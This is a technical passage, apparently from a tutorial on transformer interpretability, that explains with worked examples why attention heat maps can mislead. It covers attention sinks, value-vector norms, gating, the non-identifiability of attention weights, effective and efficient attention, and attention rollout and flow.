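
A softmax head always returns a weighted average of the values, so in the worked example, with values 10, 20 and 30, no query can bring the output below 10. Sparsemax and entmax have the same limit because they cannot give every token a weight of zero, as *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* (2026) points out.

A head can still return almost nothing if one token has a high score and a value near zero. Suppose the example has a fourth token with score 6 and value 0.

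| Token | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.002 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Second | 1 | 0.007 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Third | 2 | 0.018 | 30 | 0.53 |
| Fourth | 6 | 0.973 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1.000 | | 0.69 |

The output falls from 25.75 to 0.69, so the residual connection carries the token's existing vector forward almost unchanged. Another query can give the fourth token a very low score, and the head then works as before.

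Several large values could also cancel to give a small output, but not when one token has nearly all the weight. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove this with a short argument. Let token $s$ have a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, let no value be longer than $V$, and let the output be no longer than $\delta$. The other tokens together add at most $\epsilon V$, so

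$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon} .$$

If token $s$ has an attention weight of 0.9, no value vector is longer than 1, and the output is no longer than 0.05, then the value vector of $s$ has length at most 0.17.

### Weighted value vectors

A heat map leaves out the values, so it cannot distinguish a no-op from a large contribution. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, put the values back in. After averaging, each head multiplies the result by its part $W_O$ of the layer's output matrix. This step is linear, so we can apply it to each value before taking the average:

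$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)\, W_O ,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$, and $W_V$ and $b_V$ produce its value. The term $w_{ij} f(x_j)$ is the *weighted value vector*, which is what token $j$ adds to the head's output for query $i$. Kobayashi and colleagues measured its length, also called its norm.

They applied this to BERT-base, the version Clark and colleagues had studied, using 992 sequences from Wikipedia. The separators still had large weights, but their weighted value vectors were generally small. The table gives the rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of $f(x)$, which is −1 if a larger weight always goes with a shorter vector.

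| Tokens | Rank correlation of weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separators | −0.69 |
| Marker at the start of the text | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

Separators tend to have large weights and short vectors, as a no-op requires. For ordinary tokens, weight and length are nearly unrelated. Length also varies only moderately, with a standard deviation within a head that averages 22% of the mean, so when one ordinary word has five times the weight of another, it will usually have the larger weighted vector too. A heat map of BERT is most misleading about special tokens and punctuation.

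Common words also tend to have shorter vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least common and compared the ranks with lengths and weights averaged over all heads. The correlation was 0.75 with the length of $f(x)$ and 0.06 with the weight, so BERT reduces the contribution of common words mainly through vector length, which a heat map of the weights does not show. Without special tokens, commas and full stops, the correlations are 0.69 and 0.28, so among ordinary words the weights also reduce the contribution of common words somewhat.

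Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a Transformer to translate German into English. They linked each English word to the German word with either the largest weight or the longest weighted vector, and compared these links with ones made by people. A decoder processes each English word twice, first to predict it and then as input for predicting the next word, so they tried the weights from both steps. The table gives alignment error rates (lower is better), averaged over five training runs.

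| Step | Layers | Weights | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the word | Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Predicting the word | Average of all layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Reading the word in | Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Reading the word in | Average of all layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |

Norms do better in every row, partly because the end-of-sentence token gets large weights but has short vectors. Norms reach 25.0, which is comparable to the 28.4 of fast_align, a dedicated alignment program. But the choice of step and the choice of layer each make a bigger difference than the choice between weights and norms. Also, agreement with links made by people is a sign of plausibility, not faithfulness.

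### Direction and cancellation

A norm measures a vector's length but not its direction, so it doesn't show when opposite vectors cancel. Suppose three tokens have weighted value vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1). Their norms are 3, 3 and 1, which makes the third token look least important. But the first two vectors cancel, so the output is (0, 1), the third token's vector. When Kobayashi and colleagues combined heads, they added each token's vectors across heads before measuring the length, which accounts for cancellation between heads but not between tokens.

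Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each weighted vector reaches in the direction of the output $o$:

$$c_j = \frac{o \cdot w_j f(x_j)}{\|o\|^2} = w_j\; \frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|o\|}\; \cos(o, f(x_j)) .$$

These contributions sum to 1, like attention weights, but they can be negative. In the case with the two opposing vectors, they are 0, 0 and 1. In the original worked example, they are 0.035, 0.190 and 0.775.

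They compared the measures on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ranked the tokens by each measure, zeroed the values of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens in every layer, and recorded the change in perplexity. Attention weights were worst at identifying the important tokens, weights multiplied by norms did better, and contributions did best at every removal rate. The main comparison excluded no-op tokens from removal, because removing them would have disproportionately hurt the results for weights and norms. The advantage of contributions therefore also holds among ordinary tokens.

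A token whose contribution is zero can still affect the output. Setting the first of the three vectors to zero changes the output from (0, 1) to (−3, 1). The contribution describes how the existing output is made up, while removing the token also shows what it had been cancelling.

### Attention sinks in language models

In models that generate text, the first few tokens are the counterpart of BERT's separators. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found this while trying to run language models on endless text. To save memory, a program can keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. When Xiao and colleagues kept the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, Llama-2-13B's perplexity was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their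 content hardly mattered.

Xiao and colleagues found heavy attention to the first token throughout Llama-2-7B, except in the bottom two layers. They called such tokens *attention sinks* and attributed them to the requirement that attention weights sum to 1. A query with no good match must still distribute its full weight, and in a model with a causal mask, the first tokens are the only ones that almost every query can attend to.

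A sink adds little to the output, but deleting it badly distorts the output because its weight then goes to the other tokens and increases their contributions. In the enlarged example, the fourth token's weighted value vector has length 0, yet deleting that token raises the output from 0.69 to 25.75.

In GPT-2 Medium, the first token receives 52% of all attention and has the largest weight for 76% of query-head pairs, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024). *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used newer models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counts the heads of Llama 3.1 in which the first token's average weight is at least 0.8.

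| Llama 3.1 model | Heads | Share with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1,024 | 46% |
| 70 billion | 5,120 | 73% |
| 405 billion | 16,128 | 78% |

In the largest model, these heads alone put at least 63% of all attention on the first token. Barbero and colleagues report almost 80% for a typical prompt.

### How sinks form

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained many small models to find out when sinks appear. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average weight exceeded 0.3. In their standard set-up, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. Models trained on little enough data had no sinks.

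Whether a head has a sink depends little on the text. In Llama-3-8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. But when a single token was repeated throughout, no head had one, because all positions then have identical vectors.

In Llama-3-8B, the first token's key and value vectors are unusually short. The short key lowers the sink's weight through the key-length factor in the kernel identity, but the token still gets a high score because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces this to a few early feed-forward blocks that give certain tokens' vectors some very large entries. Normalisation then turns these tokens into nearly the same vector in every text, so their keys hardly vary, and some heads learn queries that match this nearly fixed key.

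Xiao and colleagues' experiment with line breaks suggests that the sink depends on position. However, *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that when the special start token of Llama-3.2-3B is moved to position 16, a sink forms there from layer 1 on. Training can tie the sink to either the start token or the first position. Barbero and colleagues trained small models in which a start token always came first. When that token was removed, the sink vanished and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. When the start of the training text varied, the sink formed on whatever token came first, and adding a start token made no difference.

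Gu and colleagues also tested whether a key can be a sink when its value contributes nothing. They gave each head an extra trainable key with its value fixed at zero. The extra key became the sink in 73% of heads, the first token was no longer a sink in any head, and the loss stayed practically the same. When they instead fixed the value to a vector of large length, only 1.5% of heads used the extra key as a sink, and 26% went back to the first token. This is good evidence that heads use a sink because its value is small.

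### Why models may need sinks

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect deep models from *over-mixing*. Attention replaces vectors with averages, and repeated averaging makes the vectors of different tokens more and more alike. A head that puts its weight on a sink changes those vectors little.

For example, one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, puts nearly all its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and on the start token otherwise. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head makes a large change when it attends to the apostrophe and almost none when it attends to the start token. Barbero and colleagues compare the head to an if-else statement.

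They also replaced one word in a prompt, for example "greatest" with "best", and followed the change through Gemma's layers. The change spread much further when they removed the start token. This fits their account, but Gemma was trained with a start token, so some of the disturbance may have other causes. In small models they trained themselves, sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and became more common with longer texts, where there are more tokens to mix.

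The evidence that models need sinks in particular is weaker. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with sigmoid scores that do not have to sum to 1. In models with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, while the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. Diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, also have sinks, but *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites findings that these sinks move between rounds and that masking them does little harm. Models seem to need some way to reduce a head's output, and a sink seems to be the easiest one to learn under softmax with a causal mask.

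### Gated attention

Xiao and colleagues tested Evan Miller's proposed fix, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator. This is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are both zero. Its score is always 0, so for a head to output almost nothing, all other scores must be far below zero. A small model trained this way still relied on its first tokens as sinks.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, instead multiply each head's output by a *gate*, a learned factor between 0 and 1:

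$$o'_i = \sigma(x_i W_g) \odot o_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of the querying token, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A gate near 0 lets the head abstain whatever its attention weights are. They trained models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and tried several kinds of gate.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
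|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On the output, one factor per entry | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| On the output, one factor per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the output, same factors for every token and text | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On the output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The pattern fits the idea that sinks are a way to abstain. Much of the sink remains with a gate on the values, which depends on the token that supplies the value and so cannot close for one query and open for another. Much of it also remains with a gate that never falls below 0.5, which cannot close at all. The gate on the values also removed most of the enormous entries described above, so a sink can evidently exist without them. Perplexity improves with every gate, even where the sink survives, so removing sinks explains at most part of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues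 attribute another part to the nonlinearity that a gate adds between the value and output matrices.

Gating makes heat maps look more informative because the weight now falls on the words of the text, but the maps do not show the gate. In the original three-token example, a gate of 0.027 reduces the output to 0.69, the same value as with the sink. The heat map still shows weights of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, as if the head were fully active. In the best model in the table, the average gate was only 0.116.

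*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test of a learnable sink, like the one in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, as a replacement for the first-token sink. The learnable sink took over most of the first token's weight in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left the learnable sink out of their final design.

### Sinks that carry information

A token that receives large weights from all the other tokens does not always contribute little. Fesser and colleagues studied vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, and found two kinds of sink that look the same in a heat map. In the early and middle layers of DINOv2-G, most sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, as a no-op requires. In deeper layers, many sinks had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every token, which the researchers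 call *broadcasting*.

They confirmed the difference between the two kinds of sink by changing their values. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero made little difference to the final image vectors, while giving it an ordinary value disrupted them. Removing a broadcasting sink's contribution had a larger effect. Adding gates eliminated the no-op sinks but increased the number of broadcasting ones. An analyst therefore has to check a sink's value before ignoring it.

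Cunningham and Muça Cirone find that even a no-op sink may do more than absorb weight. In language models, the first token's value tends to point against the other tokens' values. They conclude that sinks suppress information a head has picked up from many weak matches. If the fourth token in the enlarged example had a value of −0.7 instead of 0, it would cancel nearly all of the remaining 0.69.

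### Heat maps with a sink

When most of the weight is on a sink, a heat map shows one dark column and little else. If the sink has 80% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, the other tokens average 0.0002 each. The map correctly shows that the head is mostly inactive, but a reader who assumes that darker tokens matter more would conclude that the prediction depends mainly on the start token.

A common remedy is to drop the sink and divide the remaining weights by their sum. This makes differences between the words easier to see and preserves the ratios of their weights. But it multiplies each row by a different factor, which hides whether the head contributed anything to the output. In the table, the sink with value 0 receives 97.3% of one query's weight and 10% of another's.

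| Query | Sink | Other weights | Other weights, renormalised | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly inactive | 0.973 | 0.002, 0.007, 0.018 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 0.69 |
| Active | 0.100 | 0.081, 0.220, 0.599 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 23.18 |

After renormalising, the two rows are identical, although one output is more than thirty times as large as the other. Renormalising gives the weights the head would use if the sink were deleted, and Xiao and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can fail badly in that state. Plotting the lengths of the weighted value vectors avoids this problem, because the sink looks pale without being removed and the inactive row stays pale.

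Sinks also distort averages over many heat maps. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* measured how attention, averaged over all layers and heads, falls with distance. In Llama-3.2-1B it fell by about 87% between distances of 5 and 95 tokens, then jumped at 100 tokens to 3.7 times its value at distance 5. The jump occurred because the sampling made the position 100 tokens back the first token of the text.

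## Different weights that give the same output

In the worked example, with query 1, keys 0, 1, 2 and values 10, 20, 30, the attention weights are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and the output is 25.75. If we take 0.1 from the second token's weight and give 0.05 to each of the others, the second token adds 2 less to the output, the first adds 0.5 more and the third adds 1.5 more, so the output stays the same.

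In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that different weights can give the same output in every softmax head once the text is long enough relative to the dimension of the head's value vectors. They call the weights for a given text *identifiable* if the head's output determines them uniquely, and they conclude that the lack of identifiability in long texts challenges the direct interpretation of attention weights.

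### A proof by counting dimensions

Suppose a text has $n$ tokens and each value vector has $d_v$ entries. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' value vectors after the head's output map. For a row of weights $w$, the head's output is $wT$. Adding $\delta$ to the weights does not change the output if $\delta T = 0$. The new weights $w + \delta$ are valid if they sum to 1 and none is negative.

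The rank of $T$ is the number of linearly independent rows it has. It is at most $d_v$, because $T$ is a product of matrices, one of which maps each token's vector to a vector with $d_v$ entries. The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of any of its factors. The changes $\delta$ with $\delta T = 0$ form the null space of $T$. By the rank-nullity theorem, the dimension of this space is $n$ minus the rank of $T$, so it is at least $n - d_v$.

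Keeping the sum of the weights at 1 requires the entries of $\delta$ to add up to zero. This is one more linear condition, and it removes at most one dimension:

$$\dim\{\delta : \delta T = 0,\ \textstyle\sum_i \delta_i = 0\} \;\ge\; n - d_v - 1 .$$

The last requirement is that no weight is negative. Softmax weights are strictly positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. The longest allowed step is the smallest value of $w_i/|\delta_i|$ among the tokens whose weight decreases.

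The worked example has three tokens, and each value has one entry, so there is $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$ free direction. This direction is $(1, -2, 1)$, since $10 - 40 + 30 = 0$.

| Multiple of (1, −2, 1) added | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.090 | 0 | 0.425 | 0.575 | 25.75 |
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 25.75 |
| 0.122 | 0.212 | 0 | 0.788 | 25.75 |

The output does restrict the weights. In every set of weights that gives the same output, the third token has the largest weight, between 0.575 and 0.788. The weights can vary less as attention sharpens. With a query of 10, no weight can change by more than 0.00005 without changing the output.

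In BERT, value vectors have 64 entries, so for a text of 128 tokens, each query's weights can change in at least 63 independent directions without changing the output. Newer models leave far more free directions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists heads of dimension 64 and a context of 131,072 tokens in the layers with full attention, which gives more than 131,000 free directions when the context is full. Different weights can also give the same output in shorter texts, because weight can move between two tokens with the same value vector in a text of any length.

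The alternative weights can look very different from the original ones. *Value-aware Approximate Attention* (2021) applies Carathéodory's theorem, which implies that at most $d_v + 1$ tokens are needed to reproduce any output exactly. The top and bottom rows of the table use only two. For a head with 64-entry values and a text of 10,000 tokens, 65 tokens are enough, so a heat map with 9,935 white cells could show weights that give the same output as the original ones. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) gives a shorter version of the non-uniqueness proof, starting from equal weights on all tokens.

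### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed to subtract the part of the weights that has no effect. They project the weights onto the null space of $T$ and call the remainder *effective attention*:

$$w^{\text{eff}} = w - \mathrm{proj}_{\text{null}(T)}\, w , \qquad w^{\text{eff}}\,T = wT .$$

In the worked example, the effective attention weights are proportional to the values: 0.184, 0.368 and 0.552. They give the output 25.75 but sum to 1.104. All three rows of the table have the same effective attention because it depends only on the output and the values. It has the smallest sum of squares of any set of numbers that produces the output.

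Effective weights can also be negative, because the projection only has to reproduce the output. If the first value were −10, the output would be 23.95 and the effective weights would be −0.171, 0.342 and 0.513. Brunner and colleagues considered a projection that keeps the weights valid, but found the result hard to interpret. They also suggested that the signs may carry useful information.

"On Identifiability in Transformers" compared effective and raw attention in BERT on the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues used. The two were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, and beyond that their correlation fell steadily as the texts got longer. Averaged over heads, raw attention had a large peak on the separator tokens in the middle layers and a sharp peak on punctuation in the last layers. Both peaks disappeared in effective attention.

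The disappearance of the separator peak fits the view that attending to a separator is a no-op. A token with a value of zero always has an effective weight of zero, like the sink in the enlarged example, whose raw weight is 0.973. But effective attention reveals no-op separators only in long texts. In a text of 60 tokens, it equals raw attention, so a separator keeps its whole peak however short its value vector is. The weighted value vector of such a separator is short in a text of any length.

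Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested effective attention more widely, on BERT models fine-tuned for five language tasks. They used a classifier to sort 1,000 attention maps by visual pattern. With effective attention, the share of maps showing vertical stripes, which mostly come from separators and the start marker, fell from 32% to 13% on MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task, and from 36% to 14% on a sentence-similarity task. In the last layer, the separator no longer dominated on four of the five tasks. The start marker kept its weight, although it had faded along with the separators in the one passage that Brunner and colleagues examined closely.

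The result for MRPC is puzzling because Brunner and colleagues give the average length of its texts as 58 tokens, and for most texts of that length there should be nothing to subtract. Padding, the filler tokens that bring all texts in a batch to a common length, may explain the result. If Sun and Marasović included the padding in $T$, the null space would be larger than it is for the text alone.

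### Weights that queries and keys can produce

The proof treats the weights as numbers that anyone may set freely, but a head has to compute them from queries and keys. In the worked example, a query $q$ gives the keys 0, 1 and 2 the scores 0, $q$ and $2q$. The weights are then proportional to 1, $e^q$ and $e^{2q}$, so the square of the middle weight always equals the product of the outer two. If we add $t$ times $(1, -2, 1)$, this condition becomes

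$$(0.245 - 2t)^2 = (0.090 + t)(0.665 + t) ,$$

which holds only for $t = 0$ and $t = 0.578$. The second solution makes the middle weight negative. No other query therefore gives the output 25.75 with these keys and values.

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected to the proof on the grounds that the size of the queries and keys limits which weights are possible. If queries and keys have $d_k$ entries, the table of scores between all pairs of tokens has a rank of at most $d_k$. The model cannot produce an alternative table of weights that would require scores of a higher rank.

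*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) showed that a head's width can limit which attention weights it can produce. If a head has at least as many dimensions as the text has tokens, and the token vectors are linearly independent, suitable query and key matrices can produce any table of positive attention weights. Narrower heads can't always do this. In the paper's example, two tokens have the one-entry vectors 1 and 0. The token with vector 0 has a score of 0 with every key, so it must weight both tokens equally, whatever the matrices are.

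To test their objection, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on IMDb film reviews and examined reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 random alternative tables of valid weights that left the outputs unchanged. Every alternative required scores of a higher rank than the head's limit of 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because low-rank tables are so rare among all tables that random sampling would miss them even if there were infinitely many. Such tables exist in the worked example if the keys may change with the query. With keys 0, 0.5 and 2 and a query of 0.88, the weights are 0.120, 0.186 and 0.695, and the output is again 25.75. Any other query can be adjusted in the same way to keep its own output.

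Counting parameters suggests that larger heads have this freedom too. With 128 tokens and 64 entries in each key and value, the 128 rows of weights can change in 8,064 independent directions without changing the outputs, if the rank of the scores is not limited. Scores of rank 64 have 12,224 degrees of freedom that affect the weights. Preserving all the outputs uses up 8,192 of them and leaves 4,032, half as many as without the rank limit. By the same count, none would be left with keys of 37 entries or fewer, which supports the view of Bhardwaj and colleagues that shorter keys make the weights more identifiable.

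Even with fixed keys, different weights can give the same output. If the values in the worked example were 10, 30 and 10, the queries 1 and −1 would both give the output 14.89, with the first and third weights swapped. With the original values, each output comes from only one set of weights because the values increase with the keys.

*On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller, 2021) shows that narrow heads can produce many weight patterns if the token vectors can change while the query and key matrices stay fixed. For any table of weights with only a few non-zero entries in each row and column, some input makes the head approximate that table, and the required width grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. But changing the token vectors normally changes the values too, so this result does not give different weights that produce the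 same output.

### Making the weights identifiable

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried two changes to the architecture. The first shortens the keys. The second lengthens the values from 64 entries to 512, the maximum length of their texts, and adds the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. On IMDb, the long values remained linearly independent up to about 380 tokens. The table shows test accuracy on four of their ten data sets.

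| Data set | Standard, key length 1 | Standard, key length 64 | Long values, key length 1 | Long values, key length 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 88.4% | 80.3% | 88.8% | 87.7% |
| SNLI | 67.5% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
| Yelp | 91.3% | 85.7% | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 69.5% | 61.6% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Neither change reduces accuracy here. But a key with a single entry can only place tokens along a line, and if such short keys work best, the task probably doesn't need very detailed attention. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect that harder tasks may require longer keys. Long values are also impractical for current language models, since a context of 131,072 tokens would need values with about as many entries.

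Observing more outputs can help when one is not enough. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, recover the scoring matrix of every head in a one-layer attention model without looking inside it. They give the model one altered token and $m$ copies of another, and vary $m$. Each head's response fades at its own rate as $m$ grows, which lets them separate the heads. The method can't tell apart heads with identical scoring matrices, and it assumes exact outputs. For eight heads and token vectors of 512 entries, it needs about 8.4 million chosen inputs.

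Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, proves a similar result for deeper networks with one softmax head per layer and no residual connections or feed-forward networks. Except in special cases, the outputs over all inputs determine each layer's scoring matrix, and so the weights for every text. This is consistent with the result of Brunner and colleagues, who ask what can be inferred from the output for one text. Even when the outputs over all inputs determine the scoring matrices, recovering them can be hopeless in practice. In a four-layer example with very small queries and keys, Konda found that changing one combination of parameters changed the outputs by only about $4 \times 10^{-92}$ times as much.

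### Efficient attention

In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) accept that raw weights are not identifiable and look for a better projection. They argue that an explanation is faithful only if different weights would have led to a different prediction. Effective attention meets this condition for the head's output, but they object that its weights need not be a probability distribution, which makes them hard to read as a mixture of tokens.

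Their *efficient attention* removes only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor the sum of the weights. In the worked example, this means subtracting the component along $(1, -2, 1)$, which leaves weights of 0.046, 0.333 and 0.621. These sum to 1 and give the output 25.75.

Efficient weights can be negative, although Naim and Asher also claim to prove that they never are. In the worked example, a query of 3 gives raw weights of 0.002, 0.047 and 0.950, and efficient weights of −0.141, 0.333 and 0.807. The first efficient weight is negative whenever the output exceeds 26.67. Their proof is correct for two tokens, but the step from $n$ tokens to $n+1$ does not follow.

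They tested the method on four of the classification data sets from the 2019 dispute, using a model with a single attention layer. Replacing the raw weights with the efficient ones changed the predictions very little, with a root-mean-square difference of 0.02 to 0.03. The algebra guarantees that any difference comes only from numerical error. They also replaced every weight $w$ with $1 - w$ and found that both the efficient attention and the predictions changed. In a text of 100 tokens such weights sum to 99, which no softmax can produce, so we can learn little from this test about changes that could happen in the model.

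### Recovering the weights and causing the output

The fact that other attention weights could give the same output doesn't show that the recorded weights played no part in producing it. Suppose a receipt for €12 lists items at €5 and €7. Items at €4 and €8 would give the same total, but this total still came from €5 and €7. The prices can't be worked out from the total alone, but they can be read from the receipt. Similarly, attention weights don't have to be inferred from the output, because the program computes them first and can record them.

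The three sets of weights in the first table also give different outputs if we delete the second token and rescale the other two weights to sum to 1. The output becomes 30 with the weights in the top row, 27.62 with the original weights and 25.75 with those in the bottom row. We could recover the weights exactly by raising each value by 1 in turn and measuring how much the output changes.

Effective and efficient attention lose this information because they are the same for all three rows. The second token has an effective weight of 0.368 and an efficient weight of 0.333, but raising its value by 1 raises the output by 0.245, which is its raw weight. The part of the weights that these methods discard doesn't affect the output at the current values, but it can when the values change.

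Because different weights can give the same output, non-uniqueness counts against a stronger reading of a heat map, that the head needed these particular weights to produce its output. In the worked example, the head could have produced the same output with a second weight of zero. Naim and Asher's counterfactual therefore fails for some changes to the raw weights but holds for many others. For instance, moving 0.1 from the third token to the first lowers the output by 2.

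Explanations based on other parts of a network have a similar problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions such as "exactly one of the two inputs is true". They then searched each network exhaustively for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found many perfect circuits in the same network and several consistent interpretations of a single circuit. They leave open whether an explanation must be unique, since it might be enough for it to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it.

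## From one layer's weights to the input words

An attention heat map usually labels its rows and columns with the words of the text. In the first layer these labels are accurate, because each vector represents one token and its position. From the second layer on, the vector at the position of "bank" also contains information from other words, and each further layer averages vectors that are already mixtures. A large weight on "bank" in layer 10 shows that a head drew on the vector at that position, but the information it drew may have come from "river", eight words earlier.

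### Token identity and mixing in BERT

Brunner and colleagues, who proved that weights in long texts are not identifiable, also measured this mixing in BERT. They used 408 examples from the paraphrase data set MRPC, averaging 58 tokens each. For each layer, they trained a map from the vector at each position back to the input vector of the token at that position. They counted a token as identified if the map's output was closer to that token's input vector than to any other token's in the text. On held-out texts, a linear map still identified 93% of the tokens from the last layer.

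The input vectors also encode position, which may have helped the map. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the whole result, because other researchers had found that BERT discards much of the positional information after layer 3.

A token can be recognisable and still make up only a small part of a vector. To measure its share, Brunner and colleagues calculated how strongly the vector $e_j$ at position $j$ reacts to a small change in each input token $x_i$:

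$$c_{ij} = \frac{\|\partial e_j / \partial x_i\|}{\sum_k \|\partial e_j / \partial x_k\|} .$$

The shares for one vector sum to 1.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

In the last layer, a position's own token accounts for about a tenth of the vector's sensitivity, roughly six times an even share in a text of 58 tokens (1.7%). Labelling the position with that token on a heat map is therefore not arbitrary, but most of the sensitivity is to other tokens. Much of this is to neighbouring words, although distant words gain influence in the later layers.

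### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing weights back to the input. *Attention rollout* takes three steps:

1. Average the weights of all heads in a layer, which gives one matrix $W$ per layer with one row per query.
2. Average this matrix with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection: $A = \tfrac12 W + \tfrac12 I$.
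3. Multiply the matrices across the layers: $R = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$.

Each entry of $R$ is a sum over all paths from an input token to a final position, where each path contributes the product of the weights along it. Each row of $R$ sums to 1, like a row of attention weights.

Suppose a text has two tokens and a model has two layers, with these weights:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

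Averaging with the identity and multiplying gives

$$A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.525 & 0.475 \\ 0.435 & 0.565 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Suppose the prediction uses the vector at the second position. That position's row in the last layer's heat map is 0.9 and 0.1, so the first token looks decisive. Rollout gives 0.435 and 0.565, which puts the second token ahead. The second token also comes out ahead without the identity matrix (0.24 and 0.76). The order changes because the first position took most of its content from the second token in layer 1.

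Rollout assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection, but in a real layer the split depends on the lengths of the vectors. Rollout also ignores the values, so if a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a sink with a value near zero, rollout still counts this as a transfer of content. It leaves out the feed-forward layers as well.

### Attention flow

*Attention flow* uses the same matrices but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe. A word's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and the final vector. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and paths that share a pipe must split its capacity.

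In the example, the first token's flow is 0.45 through the first position and 0.30 through the second, or 0.75 in total. The second token's flow is 0.40 + 0.55 = 0.95. The tokens rank in the same order as under rollout, but their scores no longer sum to 1, because each token's flow is calculated separately using the network's full capacity.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer Transformer that reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the right answer depends on "key", not "cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. They ranked the words by this change, ranked them again by gradients, and compared each ranking with those from attention. The table gives average rank correlations over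 2,000 sentences.

| Weights traced from | Raw, replacement | Rollout, replacement | Flow, replacement | Raw, gradients | Rollout, gradients | Flow, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Layer 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 | −0.06 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Layer 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

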